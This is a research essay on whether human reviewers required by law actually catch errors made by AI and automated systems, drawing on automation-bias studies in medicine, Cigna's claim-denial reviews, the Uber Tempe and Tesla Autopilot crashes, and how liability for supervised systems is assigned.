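The client and the solicitor check different things. Before a letter goes out, Garfield asks the client to review the facts in it. The client knows whether the customer paid the invoice, but probably not whether the claim is too old to bring. A solicitor can judge whether the claim is too old, but has to take the client's word about the payment. Approval by the client and a solicitor therefore covers more than approval by two solicitors would.

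Garfield's founder, Philip Young, planned to check every document at first and move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Checking every document is expensive relative to Garfield's prices. If a solicitor's time costs £120 an hour, one minute of checking uses up the whole £2 fee for a reminder.

Sampling by risk would let Young concentrate on disputed or unusual claims, where mistakes are more likely, but it would not give a reliable error rate for the rest. To get one, Garfield would also need to check some ordinary documents at random. The SRA's announcement does not specify how many claims must pass, or how few errors there must be, before the closer oversight ends.

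The move to sampling seems to have taken longer than the launch plan implied. After the *Mazur* court ruling raised questions about who may conduct litigation, Young wrote that a qualified solicitor checks each document before Garfield sends it. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that Young himself was that solicitor at the time. In April 2026, a year after the authorisation, Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer still checked documents that language models had helped create.

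Young also said that lawyers rarely changed anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, since a tired solicitor can introduce an error into a correct letter. But a low rate of changes shows only that the lawyers usually agreed with the documents, and Young was describing a review process that he had largely carried out himself. To support his claim, somebody independent would have to check how many of the lawyers' changes improved the document.

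Garfield, an AI-powered law firm, won its first trial in June 2026. A freelance consultant used it to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield produced the claim, four witness statements and the bundle of trial documents, and a human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users had started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000.

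Young took it as a compliment that the judge and the other side's lawyers used the documents without comment. Their scrutiny is a check that Garfield doesn't pay for. It is missing when a debtor has no lawyer or never responds, and a mistake in Garfield's documents would be most likely to go unnoticed in those cases. At 600 claims in just over a year, about a dozen a week, one solicitor can still read everything, but that would be very difficult with ten times as many.

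In February 2026, the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which applies fixed rules to questions such as whether someone qualifies for a visa, and flags matters of judgement for a person. That seems a better use of a lawyer's time than approving routine letters. However, Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, warned that such a system may fail to recognise an exception. The person would then never see that case.

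The SRA issued a warning note on AI in August, and Cox (2026) sought specialist lawyers' views on it in *'Shocked it has taken them so long'*. *Competence in an AI world* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that by November neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator had provided a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI work is effective. If Garfield moves from full checks to sampling, the SRA may have to rely largely on the firm's own account of how well the full checks had worked.

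## Do the people required by these conditions catch the system's errors?

Lawyers' oversight of AI may be hard to assess, but researchers have tested human overseers in medicine, child welfare and criminal justice. In many of these tests, the overseers missed a large share of the system's errors. Some groups did much better, usually because they could check the system's output against something else they knew.

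### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate, and American judges often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Policies that require meaningful human input depend on reviewers understanding the algorithm, but explanations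 can make people trust its wrong advice more.

Green also concludes that these policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about the program's errors and biases but was reassured that judges could disagree with its scores. Green replies that a court that doesn't trust a tool should insist on a better one or keep it out of sentencing, because discretion doesn't make the scores more accurate.

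This second conclusion depends heavily on the first. If judges reliably caught COMPAS's errors, their discretion would be a good reason to allow it. The evidence for the first conclusion comes partly from laypeople making simulated decisions, and all of it predates current language models. Green also counts the judges' extra detentions as bad overrides, which partly reflects his view of how cautious courts should be. Later experiments mostly support him on the direction of the problem, but some reviewers catch errors, including a group of child-welfare workers he mentions.

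### How reviewers come to miss errors

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, such as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it, or errors of commission, such as when a radiologist recalls a healthy patient because the software marked something.

Green argues that reviewers also have a harder job than the people they replaced, because judging a prediction is harder than making one. This isn't always true, since a solicitor can check that a cited case exists much faster than they could write the document. But nobody can look up whether a risk score that combines dozens of factors is right.

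People are more likely to defer to an answer when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Missing information therefore not only hides particular errors but also gives a reviewer a reason not to object, if objecting would first require phoning the patient or requesting records.

Attention also declines with repetition. The testers who approved Claude Code's commands caught fewer of the dangerous ones as a session went on.

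### Why rare errors teach reviewers to defer

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 cases a day and the AI gets two of them (1%) wrong. The reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly objects to 3% of the 198 correct decisions. That makes one justified objection a day and about six unjustified ones. A reviewer who finds out how these cases end will learn that the AI was right in about six out of seven disagreements, and would naturally object less.

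If the reviewer now objects only when they feel sure, their false alarm rate might fall to 0.5% and their catch rate to 20%. Their objections are then right 29% of the time instead of 14%, so the reviewer seems to have improved. But they now miss eight of the AI's ten errors in a five-day week, up from five.

The agreement rate rises from 96.5% to 99.3%. Legion's AI needs more than 98% agreement to leave the first stage of its Utah pilot. An AI like this one would probably fail that test while the reviewer was catching half of its errors, and pass once the reviewer had learned to defer.

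A better AI makes the problem worse. If it were wrong in 10% of cases, the original reviewer would be right in about two-thirds of disagreements. If it were wrong in 0.1%, they would be right in about one in 60. In general, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, the reviewer fixes more decisions than they spoil only if

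e × c > (1 − e) × f

With a catch rate of 50%, f has to stay below about 0.5% if the error rate is 1%, but can be as high as 5.6% if the error rate is 10%.

The formula weights all mistakes equally and assumes that every objection reverses the decision. If a false alarm leads to one phone call and a missed error puts someone in hospital, six false alarms for each caught error may be acceptable. A regulator can therefore make a mediocre reviewer more useful by requiring a second look at their objections instead of letting each one settle the case.

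### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

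| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. All three groups would have met a condition that requires only a qualified radiologist.

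The experiment probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the gap also includes the help they got from correct ones. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers simulated the AI, so they measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product.

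A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham has since tested a commercial AI product. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again with the AI six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

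Part of the reason may be that readers looked at slightly fewer points in the images. On cancers that the AI had missed, eye-tracking cameras recorded readers looking at 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is small for such a large fall in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw.

The readers handled false alarms better. They cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read the same mammograms unaided. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but they have nothing to examine when a mark is missing.

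Less experienced readers may not reject false alarms as easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings in both cases. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the figures could easily change in a larger study. But a single overall catch rate would hide how well readers catch each type of error, so a regulator should ask for separate rates for misses and false alarms.

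### Physicians and language models

A language model can make a wrong answer look well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. They then showed the physicians an answer from CORA, a system that cites medical sources, and let them change their own answers.

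With CORA's advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But most of the benefit came from physicians accepting good advice, and a required reviewer also has to reject bad advice.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

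The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good or bad citations, so harder questions may explain both the convincing sources and the physicians' hesitation. Still, showing reasons is central to the American exemption for medical advice software. If reviewers treat a plausible source as proof, the feature meant to let them check the advice may stop them from rejecting it.

### When the reviewer is worse than the AI

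A reviewer can catch some errors and still make a system less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI were better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

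One research team found that working with people lowered the AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. On identifying birds, the AI alone was also 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are barely better than guessing, as with the fake reviews, can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

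This supports phased permissions, because a reviewer who improves a weak AI's results may worsen a strong one's. But most of these experiments measured average performance, and a regulator may care more about rare disasters. A reviewer who makes the AI slightly less accurate overall could still be worth having if they stop the few errors that would kill someone.

These experiments used older systems, but studies with language models have found a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it.

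The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, by giving 101 American physicians cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those limited to conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. When physicians used GPT-5.4, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

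The physicians still had something to contribute. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 and higher than they did. The loss came from how they combined the recommendations with their plans, which better procedures might fix. The study also tested physicians who asked for advice, not reviewers checking a finished decision, so it is better evidence of what people add to an AI than of how many errors they stop.

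The AI systems were also not safe enough to leave unchecked. Following their recommendations exactly could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. If physicians resemble the mammogram readers, omissions are the errors they are least likely to notice.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

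Even a skilled reviewer can't catch many errors without enough time. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that the health insurer Cigna used to reject claims. PXDX compared a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the rejections.

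According to company documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system sped up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that the case was still pending in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left.

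PXDX is a simple matching program, not a modern AI model, but its reviewers had the same job as people who approve an AI's decisions. The documents don't show how many rejections were wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and it took seven months and an outside reviewer to get the decision reversed. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would not have revealed most mistakes.

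Proper reviews would have cost much more. Cigna's target for a different kind of decision, whether to approve treatment in advance, was four minutes, which some of its doctors considered too short, according to an article republished by PNHP, a physicians' group. At four minutes each, the 300,000 rejections would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer that can satisfy the law with 100 hours of review has little reason to pay for 20,000.

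### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Reviewers may get worse at finding errors if the AI does most of the looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the most direct evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four centres introduced software that points out possible growths.

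The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in habits or patients may explain some of the fall.

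Another study found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, describes three years of results from one centre, covering more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without AI, and weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The research team included developers of the AI software, but the study followed doctors for much longer than the Polish study did.

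The evidence on skill loss is therefore mixed, and neither study measured whether doctors caught what the software missed. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Even if some skill loss is real, patients may still do better overall, as long as the software keeps working.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

The strongest evidence against Green's conclusion comes from real decisions by child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, using risk scores from an algorithm. A fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that workers were very good at identifying cases whose scores were too low, and were more likely to send them for investigation.

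The workers could notice the fault because, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains, they could see the family's correct history in the county's data systems. They also had the authority to act on it. Later outcomes also support their choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services.

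A social worker made that later decision, so it doesn't prove that the child was in danger. The fault was also unusually easy to catch because the right information was already in the records. If the formula itself had been wrong, the workers would have had nothing so clear to compare it with. But the result is more persuasive than those of many experiments because these were staff doing their normal jobs, with real families and no researcher present.

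Doctors have also done well at catching errors in some recent trials. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a Google model. The trial found that cardiologists who oversaw AMIE identified most hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice.

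A randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology is also encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without the AI's influence.

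Reviewers sometimes miss errors even when they can see the original evidence, as the radiologists who followed wrong BI-RADS suggestions could see the mammograms. The kind of error probably matters as well. A reviewer can check a miscalculated score against a written record, but a radiologist has only their own impression to compare with a suggested BI-RADS category, and the suggestion has already influenced that impression.

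### Can training or better procedures help?

Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice. For the other half, the researchers had added errors to the advice on three of the six cases.

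The physicians who got the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. If the loss came only from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although nobody had to. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. The training clearly wasn't enough to prevent the loss, and a permit that requires "trained reviewers" may allow reviewers with less training than these physicians had.

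Explanations haven't worked well either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability may be the better idea, since Vaccaro's pooled results give little support to showing probabilities.

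A more promising approach is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, but in a trial with 70 clinicians it did not outperform showing the AI's analysis first (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate*). Clinicians who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

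The AI scored 87% alone, so anchoring on its answers usually helped. The researchers didn't plant errors in its advice, so the trial doesn't show whether clinicians would catch more of them by going first or second. The trial did show that the clinician's answer influenced the AI too. In the cases that the researchers sampled, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it saw the clinician's answer first. A company that wants two independent opinions has to keep the AI from seeing the reviewer's opinion.

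Reviewers who answer before seeing the system's output can still adopt its errors. The physicians who used CORA had already recorded their answers, and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones when it was wrong. The researchers could count those 17 because the original answers were on record. Even if answering first did nothing for reviewers' judgement, it would let a regulator measure how often they abandon correct answers, which an agreement rate can't do.

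Another option is to combine independent answers from people and AI by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that such combinations were more accurate than people or AI alone because the two make different mistakes. This method requires a full human diagnosis in every case, so it saves no labour and suits a rare and dangerous decision better than a routine prescription renewal.

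Selective referral, in which the AI handles some cases and sends others to people, saves labour, but if the AI is confident in a wrong answer, the case may never reach a person who could have corrected it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. MASAI is much stronger evidence that concentrating radiologists on riskier mammograms can work, though it didn't measure how many of the AI's errors they caught.

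### From experiments to licensed products

Most experiments that test reviewers with wrong advice contain far more errors than a regulator would accept in a licensed product.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the first ten mammograms | 12 of 40 (30%) | Radiologists rated 20–46% of these correctly, depending on experience |
| Mammogram eye-tracking study, reported by AuntMinnie | 28 of 60 (47%) | Readers' median sensitivity was 39% for cancers the AI missed |
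| Pakistani trial, group with altered advice | At least 3 of 6 (50%) | Scores fell by 14 points across all six cases |
| Lung pathology trial | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) | 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong answer |

Reviewers might catch an even smaller share of the errors made by a licensed product that is rarely wrong, since frequent errors ought to make people suspicious. But a physician who signs real prescriptions has more to lose than a volunteer in an experiment and may check more carefully. The pathology trial has the most realistic error rate and one of the most encouraging results, so reviewers may still be useful when errors are rare.

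The Cigna and Allegheny County cases are more informative because they involved staff at work. Both groups had the authority to disagree with the machine. Allegheny's hotline workers also had information that didn't depend on the score, and they used it. Cigna's reviewers were all doctors, but according to former employees they had no time to open the file. Reviewers' qualifications matter, but a regulator should first ask how long they spend on each case and what they can see that the AI didn't give them.

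Doctronic's physicians partly meet these standards. They objected often enough to show that they weren't just approving everything without review, but they had only the information the AI had gathered. Safety drivers, by contrast, can see the road for themselves but may have very little time to react.

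## Who is held responsible when a supervised system fails?

The main argument for keeping a supervisor who misses most errors is that victims and courts still have someone to hold responsible. Holding someone responsible can mean making them compensate the victim, punishing them, or making them fix what went wrong. A safety driver is easy to punish, but usually can't afford to pay compensation for a death and can't rewrite the car's software.

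### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system's actions when that person had limited control over it. This can happen without anyone intending it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

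The idea of a "moral crumple zone" combines two claims, that the person had little control and that they took blame that belonged elsewhere. Elish developed it from several well-known accidents and their media coverage, which can't show how common the pattern is.

### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

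| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 45 miles per hour | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg | Kept looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Classed her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and failed to predict her path | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, but did not make an emergency stop | Kept looking down |
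| About 1 | Still did not make an emergency stop | Looked up |
| 0.02 | Was still in control as the car slowed to 39 miles per hour | Began to steer |

Uber had designed the system to leave hard braking to the operator when braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. This left the operator as the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show.

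The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The operator therefore had more control than Elish's definition suggests, and some of the blame was fair. But she couldn't have done much if she had started paying attention only when the software recognised the emergency.

Uber had also made her job harder. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. The testing unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

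The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It also criticised Arizona, which had no safety-focused process for approving tests and still hadn't created one 20 months later. The agency recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before approving their tests.

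### How the operator and Uber were treated

In March 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin calls her a "liability sponge" and argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the prosecution excused the failures of the automation's design. The term fits the criminal case well, because only the person in the driver's seat faced punishment. It is less accurate about responsibility as a whole, since Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family and the NTSB made the company's failures public.

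The operator's presence gave the state someone to convict, but Uber settled with the family. Uber was also the party that could make testing safer. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's braking system available again.

A family that can't get a settlement may find it harder to hold the company responsible, because federal law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The family would have to prove the company's failures with other evidence.

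### The Autopilot verdict

A Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the human supervisor had plainly failed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay ready to intervene. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

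Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether defects in Autopilot had been a "substantial factor". McGee admitted that he hadn't driven safely, but the judge did not think this automatically made him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately, partly because information about the risks might be hard to find in the car's touchscreen manual.

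According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the victims argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The camera is the most relevant to human presence requirements because it would have helped the driver supervise the system.

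In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed. The Chamber argues that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It warns that the verdict would make manufacturers insurers of every injury connected to a new technology. The accelerator is Tesla's best argument, since a driver who presses it is doing more than failing to supervise. It is a weaker answer to the claim about the camera, because the camera might have made McGee look up or, earlier in the trip, stopped him from using Autopilot.

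The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court in July 2026 to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total.

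The verdict is also unusual. In 2023, a California jury cleared Autopilot after Tesla presented evidence that the driver had drunk alcohol and argued that nothing showed Autopilot was on (Fasken, 2023). The Florida trial was the first of these in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A jury may be less willing to excuse a company when the injured person never agreed to supervise its product. Most lawsuits against Tesla over crashes never reach a jury, because judges often dismiss them or the company settles (Fortune, 2025).

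### A supervisor can reduce what the company pays

McGee was not a defendant in the trial, so he won't pay the 67% of the compensation that the jury attributed to him, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The victims had sued him separately and settled. Unless that settlement was very large, they will get much less than $129 million in compensation, though the punitive damages would more than cover the difference if upheld on appeal.

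Adding a supervisor can reduce what a victim recovers, which seriously weakens the claim that supervisors help victims. Suppose a court puts a victim's losses at $10 million and finds the supervisor 67% at fault. If each party pays only its own share, the company owes $3.3 million. If the supervisor has $300,000 of insurance and no other money, the victim recovers $3.6 million in total. Without a supervisor, a company found fully at fault would have owed the whole $10 million.

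Two legal rules can prevent this. Some places let a victim collect the full amount from any party at fault, and leave that party to recover the rest from the others. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Uber's operator was an employee and so gave Uber little protection from a civil claim, whereas Tesla's customer took two-thirds of the blame. A regulator that wants a supervisor for accountability should check who employs that person and who pays if they fail.

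### Liability as part of the bargain

Companies and regulators can also negotiate over liability directly. Utah agreed not to discipline physicians who only lend their names to Doctronic's renewals, which protects professionals whose cooperation Doctronic needs. The state later barred Nolla from disclaiming liability for its AI, which prevents Nolla from passing the cost of its errors to patients.

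Insurance is another possible term. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI. This gives an injured patient a source of compensation even if no physician reviewed the renewal. Insurance may also make the system safer. Htin points out that insurers can charge less to companies that take precautions and can see patterns of failure across many companies' claims. Insurers can do this only if they have enough claims to estimate the risk, which is unlikely for the first product of its kind.

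Some laws make the company responsible for the driving when its system is in control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and make the company behind the system responsible instead. The person can still be responsible for other things, such as insurance or driving badly after taking over. A 2024 California law lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These laws suit a company that wants to remove the supervisor, because it can offer to take the blame the supervisor would have taken.

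Companies also have reasons to seek limits on their liability. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The site also reports that one of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida had recently begun working on the issue for the company. If such a bill passed, Tesla could keep requiring its customers to supervise while paying less when they failed to.

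### Newsom's veto of the drunk-driving bill

In 2026, California's legislature tried to clarify the supervisor's own responsibility. AB 2502 would have specified that, under drunk-driving laws, a person "drives" when they use automation they must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. It would not have covered someone in a car that needs no supervision and never asks a person to take over, such as a robotaxi.

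Assembly member Gail Pellerin, who wrote AB 2502, cited the case of a man who passed out in his Tesla on the Bay Bridge in 2018 with a blood alcohol level more than twice the legal limit. He told the police that he wasn't driving because the car was on Autopilot. According to CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026), the bill passed with no votes against it, and no organisation registered opposition.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September 2026. He agreed with its aim, but objected that it didn't define terms such as "driver support features". Police and courts might have to settle complicated questions about a car's software before deciding whether a drunk person had been driving. He also pointed out that the driver in the incident that prompted the bill had been convicted under existing law. He asked legislators to return with a comprehensive framework covering different technologies and traffic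 offences.

The objection about definitions has some merit, and the legislature partly caused the problem. An earlier version used the numbered levels of automation set by SAE, an engineering organisation, but the Senate replaced them with the undefined phrase. The levels would have been clearer as written definitions, but a police officer at the roadside would still have had to find out which one applied.

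Punishing a drunk supervisor is much easier to justify than punishing one whose attention drifts after hours of uneventful driving. People can choose not to get behind the wheel drunk, so the threat of punishment can deter them. Pellerin also blamed companies for misleading drivers about what their cars could do, but AB 2502 would have imposed penalties only on drivers.

### A legal standard for adequate oversight

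Htin proposes that courts ask whether the company made good supervision possible. The proposal starts from the Learned Hand formula, a traditional test for negligence. Under this test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the useful comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it prevents.

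Suppose a company tests 100 cars, and the fleet has a 20% chance each year of a fatal crash that would cost $12 million. The expected loss is $2.4 million a year. Cameras that detect distracted operators cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance of a crash to 15%, which reduces the expected loss by $600,000. Under the formula, the company would be negligent to leave them out. Putting a second operator in every car costs $6 million a year, so the formula wouldn't require it even if it prevented every crash. Many people would find that result unacceptable, and Htin acknowledges that some scholars prefer tests that don't depend on costs.

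The harder problem is that courts seldom know how much a precaution reduces the risk. Htin therefore wants to replace a vague duty to supervise with processes that a court can check:

- The company that uses the AI would have to design the supervisor's job around human abilities and train people for the system's failures.
- The developer would have to show that people can oversee its product. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
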